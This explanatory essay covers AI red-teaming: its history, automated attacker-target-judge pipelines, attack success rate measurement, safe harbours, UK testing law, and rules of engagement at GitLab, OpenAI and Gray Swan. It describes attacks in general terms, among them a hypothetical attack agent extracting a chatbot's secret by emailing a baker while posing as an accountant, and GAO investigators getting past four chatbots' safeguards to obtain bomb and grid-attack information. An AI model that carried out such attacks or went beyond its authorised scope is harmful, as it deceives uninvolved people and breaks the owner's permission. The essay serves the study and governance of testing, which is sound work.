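# Rules of conduct for red-teaming AI models, and who may stop an automated attack

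## What are red-teaming, attack agents and referees?

Red-teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find its faults before a real adversary does. The term comes from military exercises, and computer security specialists adopted it before AI developers did. In AI, the system under attack, called the target, is usually a language model or a product built on one. The red-teamer tries to make it do something its developer meant to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions or leaking private data. People do some of this work, but attack agents do a growing share. These are AI systems that plan, carry out and revise attacks with little human direction. A referee watches a test, enforces its rules and can halt it, but the three roles in the usual automated test of an AI model don't include one.

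### From war games to chatbots

Professional war games have had referees from the start. In 1824 the Prussian army adopted the Kriegsspiel ("war game"), invented by Lieutenant Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz. The Conflict Simulation Group at the University of Würzburg explains how it is played in *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019). The teams sit in separate rooms, each with its own map, and write orders to imaginary troops. Umpires in another room read the orders, settle clashes under the rules and decide how much each side learns. Only the umpires' map shows where everything really is. The Prussians called the umpires *Vertraute*, "trusted persons", and the game could not run without them. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, calls this reliance a crucial limitation.

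The colour may come from the same game. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, blue was the United States and red was the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to probe the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to probe their own defences.

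Military planners used the term broadly. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, says a red team could play the enemy, act as devil's advocate or supply independent judgment. In computer security, the term came to mean mostly a team that plays the enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team in its glossary of security terms as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". The team's purpose is to improve the defender's security. Authorization is important because the same acts without permission are an attack.

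AI red-teaming reached a wide audience in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contestants typed ordinary sentences to try to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

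Breaking into a network takes technical skill, but persuading a chatbot to misbehave may take only patience and some imagination, so almost anyone can red-team one. Somebody also has to read the chatbot's reply and decide whether it was acceptable, which is often a matter of opinion. A chatbot may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. And because the attack is only text, another language model can write it.

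Some specialists doubt that this should be called red-teaming. CSET notes the view that attacking a model through prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming, and points out that a focus on prompts leaves out model theft and data poisoning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, treats emulating real attacks on whole systems as the core of the job. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI developers mostly test what they have already built, while a red team in the older sense would question the plan first.

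There is also no agreed standard for AI red-teaming. A 2023 US executive order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which leaves nearly all the details open. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, surveyed the research and found no consensus on scope, structure or how to measure success. The testers might be hand-picked experts, a crowd or language models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming should borrow from computer security, where red teams work under formal rules of engagement. These rules, agreed before a test, specify what the testers may attack, what they must not do and when they have to stop.

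### Attacker, target and judge

Most published work now uses automated methods. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gathered 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and 190 of them used automated attacks. The typical set-up has an attacker, a target and a judge.

Suppose a bakery has a chatbot that takes orders. The bakery's owner has told the chatbot to keep the flavour of Saturday's surprise cake, pistachio, secret. To test whether it will, she has an attack agent try to get the chatbot to reveal the flavour. A second model, the judge, scores each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as a successful attack.

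After the owner presses start, the attack runs without any human involvement. In the first round, the agent asks for the flavour outright. The chatbot declines, and the judge gives the reply a 1. The agent receives the refusal and the score, then asks a less direct question about what tea would go well with the cake. The chatbot recommends one that "suits nuts". The judge scores this 4, because the reply contains a hint but not the secret. In the third round, the agent uses the hint to ask a narrower question, and the chatbot names pistachio. The judge gives this reply a 10, and the agent moves on to its next task.

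The real pipeline that Feffer and colleagues built in 2026 works similarly. Their attacker was a small open model. Its unrevised prompts failed, so the researchers added an algorithm that rewrites a prompt over several rounds. They aimed 22,500 attacks at five target models, and another model scored the replies on a ten-point scale, with the same threshold of 6.

Other tools give the attacker more options. Anthropic built Petri, an open-source program in which an "auditor" model plays the attacker. The auditor can send messages, invent tools for the target to use, go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach, or end the conversation. A judge model then rates the transcript. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has handed Petri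 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, whose *Inspect Petri* documentation lists more than 170 ready-made starting points for conversations.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge scores as successful. This rate depends heavily on what is counted in the denominator.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot has ten secrets to keep, and the agent makes five separate attempts on each, for a total of 50. The judge marks six attempts as successes, three on the cake and one on each of three other secrets. The success rate is 12% if we count attempts (6 out of 50) and 40% if we count secrets (4 out of 10). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates generally count goals met, even though the name suggests a count of attacks.

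Repeated attempts alone can raise the goal-based figure. If one attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because Huang and colleagues had counted the best of 392 responses per request for their own method but only a single response for a rival method, and reported success rates of 89% and 31% respectively. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, up to 50 times each with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study, using a similar but not identical judge, had found a 31% success rate for a single try.

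The judge makes mistakes as well, and they do not cancel out. The expected rate is:

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A judge's hit rate is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two targets, where half of all attacks succeed against each, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first target, the measured attack success rate is 60%. If it has a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The second target then looks clearly safer, but only because the judge makes different errors on each.

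The wording of the task also affects the success rate. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the pooled rate ranged from 14.9% with medium-length instructions to 19.2% with long ones. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target. A success rate therefore depends on both the target and the test, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions used.

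### The white team, and why a judge is not a referee

In security exercises, a separate group called the white team referees between a red team of mock attackers and a blue team of real defenders, according to NIST's *White Team* entry, which comes from a 2015 glossary for US national security systems. The white team enforces the rules, observes, scores, answers questions and resolves problems. It must also ensure that the exercise does not "cause operational problems for the defender's mission". It helps write the rules of engagement beforehand and normally draws the lessons afterwards. NIST's *blue team* entry adds that the referees are neutral.

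The glossary also defines "white team" more narrowly, as a few people who know in advance about an unannounced red-team operation and keep the testing within its limits. Neither definition explicitly includes the power to halt a test, but a team probably could not keep a test from disrupting a hospital's work without being able to stop it.

The automated judge does only one item on that list, scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define a judge as a function that takes the target's response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The function has no input for how the attacker got the response, who was affected along the way, or whether the attacker had permission.

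In the bakery example, suppose the attack agent has an email account. It writes to the baker, posing as the owner's accountant, and he tells it the flavour. It then asks the chatbot whether the flavour is pistachio, and the chatbot confirms it. The judge sees a reply that gives away the secret and awards a 10. A referee would have stopped the test at the email, because the owner had authorised an attack on her chatbot, not her staff. The judge's score makes the problem worse because it goes back to the agent as a sign that this approach works.

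A judge that reads whole transcripts, as Petri's does, could detect the trick, but only after the email was sent. Within Petri's loop, only the attacker, which Petri calls the auditor, can end a conversation. The researcher who launched the run can also shut it down if she is watching.

Control can also go too far. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, had promised the enemy side some free play. That side's commander complained afterwards, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the event had been more demonstration than experiment, with "an orchestration of events that precluded free play". The owner of such an exercise learns very little about a real opponent, who will not keep to the script. A red team's referee has to rule out harmful acts while leaving the attackers enough freedom to find weaknesses.

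### Three questions about conduct

Talk of "conduct" in red-teaming runs together three questions that have different answers.

One concern in red-teaming is outsiders who have not agreed to the test, such as a baker who receives a false email, a customer whose address the agent reads, or a company whose server it passes through. A model's owner is also an outsider until it gives permission. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test their closed models. They got no reply and left those models out, which narrowed their study.

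Red-teaming can also harm testers psychologically, Majumdar and colleagues note, because they spend their days with harmful content and adversarial thinking. Automation shifts this burden to the people who check the output. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, machines wrote and scored the attacks, but the researchers still had to check a sample, and so read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

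The remaining question is how testers may treat the target itself, for instance whether they may threaten it, insult it or push it into showing signs of distress. The answer depends partly on whether an AI model could be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, and partly on whether such methods find anything that milder ones miss. Good behaviour in one of these respects doesn't guarantee it in the others. An agent can be polite to the bakery's chatbot while copying out the customers' addresses, for example. It is also possible for a tester to abuse a model in a sealed laboratory without harming any outsider.

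## What makes a probe of a model improper?

Whether a probe is proper usually depends on who gave permission, which system received the prompt, what the reply contained, who else was affected and what the sender did with the result. The wording of the prompt rarely settles the question. For example, a hired tester might ask a bakery's chatbot to repeat the last delivery order it took, with the customer's name and address, to look for a privacy leak. A stalker might send the same words to find a customer's home.

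### One prompt, five tests

The bakery's owner hires a tester, Dana, and gives her written permission to attack the chatbot. A rival baker who sends the same prompt without permission is trying to steal customer data, even if the chatbot refuses him. But the owner's permission may not be enough for Dana, because the bakery only rents the language model behind its chatbot and the owner can't waive the model developer's terms. If Dana uses an attack agent, the company whose model drives the agent has terms as well, so a single prompt may need permission from three parties. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), for example, banned the use of the company's models for malicious attacks on computers and networks, but said that the company still supported the search for vulnerabilities "with the system owner's consent".

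Dana also has to stay in scope. The owner has given her a copy of the chatbot, loaded with invented customers, and told her to attack only that copy. If the copy is slow and Dana tries the prompt on the live chatbot instead, she has gone out of scope, even though both chatbots have the same owner and run nearly the same software.

Suppose the prompt works, and the copy replies with an address on a street that doesn't exist. Nobody is worse off, but the live chatbot would have given a real address. Dana can't be sure in advance that the copy will give a fake one, because the owner may have left some genuine orders in it by mistake. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that a researcher who finds a flaw that exposes other people's data should stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy of the data.

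A probe can harm people outside the test even if the model's replies are harmless. An agent that sends the prompt thousands of times on a Saturday morning might slow the bakery's live chatbot so much that customers can't order. The bakery would then lose a morning's sales, even though no address leaked and the judge recorded only failed attacks.

What the tester does with the finding also matters. Dana can report the leak so that the owner can fix it, but selling the prompt to the rival baker would misuse a test that was proper until then. Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers who publish attack results without notifying the developer skip this step.

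Authorisation is the disputed test. In computer security, it is part of the meaning of "red team", as NIST's definition shows. But Longpre and colleagues use the term for outsiders who test AI systems already on the market, with or without explicit consent. They also borrow the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of good-faith security research, which requires testers to try to avoid harming the public and to use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety, but doesn't mention the owner's permission. On this view, an outsider's probe can be proper without permission if it passes the other tests. AI developers' terms of service are much stricter.

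### How terms of service rule out safety research

Anyone who opens an account with an AI developer accepts its terms of service. These normally include a usage policy, which lists what users must not do with the model or try to get out of it. If a user breaks the policy, the company can close the account or sue. The policy is meant to deter people with bad intentions, but safety testers have to do many of the same things. For example, the only direct way to find out whether a model will write hate speech is to try to make it write some.

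Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024 and concluded that the terms of most popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the work that outside researchers had published on getting past models' safeguards. Enforcement was patchy, and often lax at OpenAI, but the researchers knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult once a company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three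 of the seven companies.

Researchers respond by choosing safer subjects. Many work on models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they can download and attack on their own machines without risking an account. Others may pick mild attacks over dangerous ones, or test text when images would be more revealing. The evidence for these effects comes from informal conversations that Longpre and colleagues had among themselves and with people they know. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred entirely, so the amount of missing research is unknown.

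Asking permission first does not always work, because companies may not reply, as Feffer and colleagues found. Some developers run access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression in the field that knowing somebody at the company helps. Because these developers choose who gets access, they may also favour friendly critics.

### A promise not to sue or ban

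Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith and within stated rules. Their proposal has legal and technical parts.

The legal half deals with lawsuits, mainly under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue somebody who accesses a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get round the technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't always clear how these laws apply to attacks made through prompts, and a researcher may not want to be the test case. Under the proposal, a company would declare good-faith research authorised under the first law, give up its claims under the second, and waive any of its own terms that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in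 good faith.

The technical half of the proposal deals with account suspensions, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would also hear appeals openly, reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended, and promise not to restrict research merely because the results might be bad for the company. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits decide who counts as a researcher by vouching for their own people, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta already had such an arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary.

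Several developers had safe harbours in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws. They might protect a tester who found a way into other users' accounts, but did not protect one who got the chatbot to produce abuse. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide who had acted in good faith, which gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues call removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new wording somewhat ambiguous.

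Longpre and colleagues argue that the safe harbour would protect people based on what they did, whoever they claimed to be. They are answering the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers. For example, a man whom a company caught asking for bomb-making instructions could say that he was only testing the safeguards. But anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection once somebody examined their conduct, so he would be no better off than if the safe harbour didn't exist.

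I find this reply convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway.

The case for judging conduct afterwards is weaker for account suspensions. If a company leaves a suspicious account open while it works out whether the user is a researcher, a real bomb-maker has more time to get instructions that no later ruling can take back. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the hard part, and that a company may need to review some exemptions in advance. Advance review looks necessary for probes about weapons, but reinstating accounts afterwards is probably enough for hate speech or biased answers, where a few extra outputs do little damage.

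A company that offers a safe harbour can give up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges.

### Outputs that are illegal in themselves

Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest case. Making or possessing it is a crime in the UK, including when the images are AI-generated. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, pointed out that firms therefore could not test for it directly without risking prosecution. A developer who owned the model, authorised the test, ran it in a sealed laboratory and deleted the results would still have committed an offence if the attack succeeded.

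The law meant to protect children was therefore hindering checks that might protect them. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister in charge of changing the law, wrote that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". Meanwhile, the problem was growing quickly. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet's percentage increase implies a total of only 13 the year before.

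The government's answer was to let the state authorise testers. The clause ministers moved in the House of Lords, as carried by the parliamentary debates website Parallel Parliament, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology can produce prohibited material or was built to do so. An earlier draft covered only child abuse material. Hanson said the new clause would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and AI advice on how to groom children.

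The bill became law on 29 April 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes. The Act gives the minister a power to permit testing. A charity can't rely on the defence until the minister has made regulations and authorised it to test, and if it starts earlier it risks prosecution like anyone else. Some early coverage made the change sound more immediate. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, reported that the government had approved charities and technology firms to test AI systems.

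The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates an offence of possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In late August 2026, the official text still listed this offence as not in force. People who acted to prevent or investigate crime have a defence. A tester might try to use it, but she would have to prove it after being charged, and it wouldn't cover the older offence of making the images.

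The Act gives companies a reason to test whether their models can generate fake intimate images of adults. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for generating them, but a defendant has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. Checking whether the safeguards work is an obvious step. However, Hanson had warned that companies faced significant legal risk in testing for this kind of image. Until the minister authorises testers, a company may face that risk when it tests its safeguards to support a defence.

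### The covert tests of 2026

Information about weapons is harder to handle, because the separate facts may already be public and the danger comes from combining them. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested whether chatbots would combine such facts. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and didn't tell the developers about the test.

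GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each on one of two scenarios. Two of the chatbots supplied information for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two supplied information for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each test took less than 12 hours. All four platforms' safeguards responded at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

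GAO's investigators put the attack plans together themselves, using the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Headlines announcing that chatbots had planned terrorist attacks therefore overstate it a little. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* also reports mistakes in the answers, including inaccurate maps and a proposed attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. GAO states that the chatbots did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months, but it had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the platforms. GAO also withheld which chatbot gave which answers, so the public can't tell whether Claude or ChatGPT helped with a bomb or with an attack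 on the grid. The tests do show that a determined user could get past the safeguards of all four chatbots.

The case for calling the tests improper is that the developers had not agreed to them and the prompts plainly broke the rules for ordinary users. Google's policy forbids generating "outputs that encourage or enable dangerous activities that would cause real-world harm". But a senator, Maggie Hassan, had asked GAO to investigate, and although a request from Congress is not the owner's consent, it does make the testers answerable to somebody. There is also a good reason for secrecy, since a company that knows about a test can watch the testers' accounts more closely than it would watch a real customer's. In the replies reported by FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the companies defended their safeguards, Anthropic criticised the method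 and OpenAI welcomed the work, but none objected to the secrecy.

With no agreed scope, GAO had to set its own limits. It modified some of its checks for safety and left some of the instructions untested. It still had to find out whether the bomb recipe was real, because a chatbot that produces dangerous-looking nonsense has a different fault from one that produces a working design. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the investigators showed the recipe to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the bomb would detonate. He was a sensible choice because he presumably already knew how to build a bomb, so showing him the recipe probably added little risk.

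The main risk to outsiders came from the secrecy, because a company can't tell a covert test from a real plot. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. If it had acted sooner and called the police, officers might have spent days looking for a nonexistent terrorist. Hassan wants AI companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement, which would make such a mistake more likely. A covert tester could reduce the risk by telling one trusted person at each company, or a contact in the police, who would act as a white team.

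GAO withheld the prompts, the recipes and the techniques for getting past the safeguards. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology audits, told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research. Developers need the withheld details, even though the public should not have them. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic thanked GAO for its care with sensitive material and asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

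In response, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and the new model refused the prompts behind them, FedScoop reports. A developer needs the exact prompts to repeat a test this way, so a tester who finds something dangerous should give them to the developer privately and leave them out of the published report.

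## What rules do human red-teamers work under?

Unlike GAO's investigators, most human red-teamers work under rules that someone else wrote, usually the target's owner or a contest organiser. These rules vary widely, even on basic matters such as when a tester has to stop.

GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, as it stood in 2024, governs a conventional security team that attacks the company's own systems. GitLab runs a platform where programmers store and build software. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has used outside experts to test its models since 2022. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opens some of its tests to the public on its Arena platform, where people compete for prizes by tricking AI models into breaking their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red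 teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, worth $300,000.

### The rules clause by clause

Gray Swan's rules change from contest to contest, so its column in this table combines several contests from 2025 and 2026.

| | GitLab's security team | OpenAI's outside testers, according to Ahmad and colleagues | Gray Swan's contestants |
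|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All systems GitLab manages; suppliers' systems, often with the owner's permission; staff laptops only if the user opts in | Models and risk areas that OpenAI chooses, sometimes with freedom to explore | The contest's own models and simulated systems |
| Forbidden acts | Entering home networks, using cameras or microphones without permission, reading browsing histories, deceiving staff by phone or through personal accounts | No list | Holding two accounts, sharing attacks early, trying to identify the anonymous models, attacking Gray Swan's own systems, ignoring an agent that strays |
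| Reporting duties | Keep a log of attacks; report urgent flaws at once | Record each finding, usually with the prompt, the output and a risk rating | Submit successful attacks through the platform; report critical flaws in Gray Swan's own systems |
| Sanctions | No stated penalty for red-teamers | No stated penalty | Disqualification and bans from future contests |
| Who settles disputes | Managers and a few insiders, under a plan written beforehand | OpenAI decides which findings break its policies | An automated judge, then human judges on appeal |

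GitLab's red team needs no approval for ordinary work on the company's own systems. A secret operation needs approval from the incident response team's leadership, the senior manager of threat management, and every "trusted participant". Trusted participants are the few people who know about the operation beforehand, so they act as a white team in NIST's narrower sense.

Suppose a security director at GitLab sees a strange login and can't tell whether it is a drill or a real break-in. She can ask in a private channel, and the red team pauses all its secret work until it has a definite answer for her. She doesn't have to show that the team did anything wrong. If the login wasn't the red team's, she can keep the team paused while her staff deal with the intruder. If it was, the operation's plan sets out whether the attack continues in secret, continues in the open or ends.

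The red team must also stop, without being told, if it suspects that it has affected a live system. It may delay reporting an ordinary flaw to see whether the defenders notice an attack that uses it. But it must immediately report any flaw that is publicly accessible and realistically exploitable, and that could expose sensitive data or disrupt the business.

Many of GitLab's rules protect its employees. An employee who volunteers her laptop can withdraw it later, even after an attack, and the red team will then delete any data it took. GitLab promises not to discipline her for falling for the attack, leaves her name out of the final report, and shows her the log of what the red team did on her machine. The team also tries not to trigger alarms at weekends or on holidays, so that drills don't disrupt colleagues' time off.

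OpenAI's instructions to testers are mostly about what to look for. They may cover what the model can do, its safeguards, which risks matter most and how to write up the results. Some testers get an early version without safeguards, which shows what the model is capable of, while others get the finished product. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

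Ahmad and colleagues warn that a newly discovered attack could help criminals, and call for strict control of access and information. They describe no penalties for testers who break the rules, though testers presumably sign contracts that cover this. After a round of testing, OpenAI decides whether each finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but describe no appeal for a tester who thinks OpenAI has dismissed a serious flaw.

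Gray Swan's rules are partly meant to keep the competition fair. In its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held in spring 2025, AI judges scored each entry immediately, and contestants who disputed whether an attack had worked could appeal to experts from the British government's AI institute. In other contests the organiser keeps more control. Under the terms of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, can change the judging criteria without notice and won't correspond about its decisions.

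Other rules in the Arena protect outsiders. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* contest told participants not to commit actual crimes or disrupt outside systems. Kahn reports that for its 2026 contest, Gray Swan built simulated environments, attacked them itself to see whether anything could escape, and monitored what the agents did. The public can test only models with safeguards. The company sometimes uses models without safeguards in private contests, where participants are vetted and sign confidentiality agreements.

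The Arena's rules on automation have changed most. In 2025, Gray Swan's general rules banned automated tools for the sake of fairness. Its weekly practice contest, *Proving Ground*, let AI tools help write an attack but required a person to send it. The *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, which began in November 2025, let contestants use AI agents to break into computer networks built for the contest. Under the October 2026 rules, a human must operate each agent under test. Gray Swan bars anyone it catches ignoring an agent that misbehaves, so a contestant can lose her place over something an agent did if she could have stopped it.

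Gray Swan's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which dates from two months before the first Arena contest, fits the contests badly. It covers any use of the company's products and bans hate speech and phishing messages, among much else, with no stated exception for contest entries. Read literally, it bars contestants from getting a model to write hate speech even when that is the task. Enforcing it that way would defeat the purpose of Gray Swan's own contests, but a clear exception would still be better than relying on the company's good sense, for the same reasons that researchers want a safe harbour.

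### What hosts and red teams owe each other

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red-teaming lacks the mutual accountability found in computer security, where the red team and the organisation it tests (the host) have duties to each other. The host defines the scope, the adversaries to imitate and the results it wants. It gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection and lets them publish their findings after a grace period. The red team uses its experience to help write the rules, follows them, and reports flaws in the agreed way. The two agree on who will warn other organisations with the same flaw. If the host takes this on, it should update the red team on its progress, and the red team should consider following up.

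As evidence, the paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on computer security. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when the two sides agree on rules. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a researcher who attacks an open model on her own computer has no one to negotiate with, and a company that agrees on rules with its testers may not publish them.

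Researchers found a flaw that let them extract a model's training data. They told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. A host should therefore do more than fix its own product if other companies' users remain exposed.

By this standard GitLab does well, though its task is easier because the host and the red team work for the same company. OpenAI's testers must give the company detailed records, but Ahmad and colleagues don't commit OpenAI to fixing the problems testers find or explaining why it hasn't. They do say that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

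Contestants in the Arena have the weakest position. Under Gray Swan's general terms, the company is not liable to them for damages of any type and gets an irrevocable licence to use their entries for any purpose. In return, contestants get a chance of a prize and often a right of appeal. They can also share their attacks. In several contests they can do so 30 days after the end, sooner than the 90 days common in computer security.

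Opponents of the security model say that AI systems are different in kind from ordinary software, and that security rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. This objection is strongest for social harms. A tester who steals a password has clearly got in, but whether a chatbot's remark is demeaning may depend on who reads it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They found that organisations often missed subtle risks to vulnerable users until after release, and recommended research with users to find them earlier. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asks who decides which risks are worth addressing and what counts as evidence of them.

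The Arena may be drawing contestants from a narrower group as its contests become more technical. The best contestant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, although he thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still learn how.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* replies that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. That is a good argument for testing both together, but many social harms have no attacker. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for careers advice and get a disparaging remark about her university.

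Security rules are therefore a poor guide to what counts as a finding, but rules about consent, records and stopping suit a social inquiry just as well. Researchers who experiment on people already follow such rules, and a study from South Korea shows how these rules can work in red-teaming.

### Harm to testers

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had 20 people try to make chatbots express prejudice against the participants' own group. All were students or graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which many South Koreans regard as inferior. Graduates encounter a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, in job interviews and even on blind dates.

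Participants filled in psychological questionnaires, attacked a chatbot for 45 minutes, then repeated most of the questionnaires. Most chose ChatGPT. They judged their own 82 attacks, counting 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had a chatbot play a parent who gossips about a tutor's university after the tutor leaves.

Participants' distress rose sharply. Kim and colleagues measured the changes using Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. For distress it was 1.08, which psychologists consider large. If the changes followed a bell curve, about six in seven participants would have felt more distressed afterwards. Negative emotions rose by almost as much (1.00), and participants became more conscious of the stigma against their group (0.71). Their esteem for the group fell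 by 0.47, which was barely statistically significant. Their self-esteem as individuals and their positive emotions did not change significantly.

Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the insults passively. Another explained why abuse from a chatbot could hurt more than abuse from one person: "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

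Failed attacks could also hurt participants. One participant never got a chatbot to say anything prejudiced, but he felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make it call him inferior. His attempts would count only as failures in an attack success rate. Others found a refusal comforting because it suggested that not everyone thought badly of them.

The study was small and had no comparison group doing a milder task for 45 minutes, so it can't separate the effect of reading abuse from the effect of hard work or of thinking about discrimination. Participants completed the second round of questionnaires straight after the attacks, so their answers can't show whether any harm lasted, although none of them reported sustained distress to the researchers. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the results may understate the risk to an unscreened group.

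Fourteen of the 20 participants still wanted more time. Several felt proud of succeeding, even when the result hurt, and some hoped their work would protect other people from the same prejudice. Most of these volunteers would not have wanted a rule that kept stigmatised groups out of red-teaming for their own good. Such a rule would also have deprived the red-teaming of their knowledge of what the prejudice sounds like.

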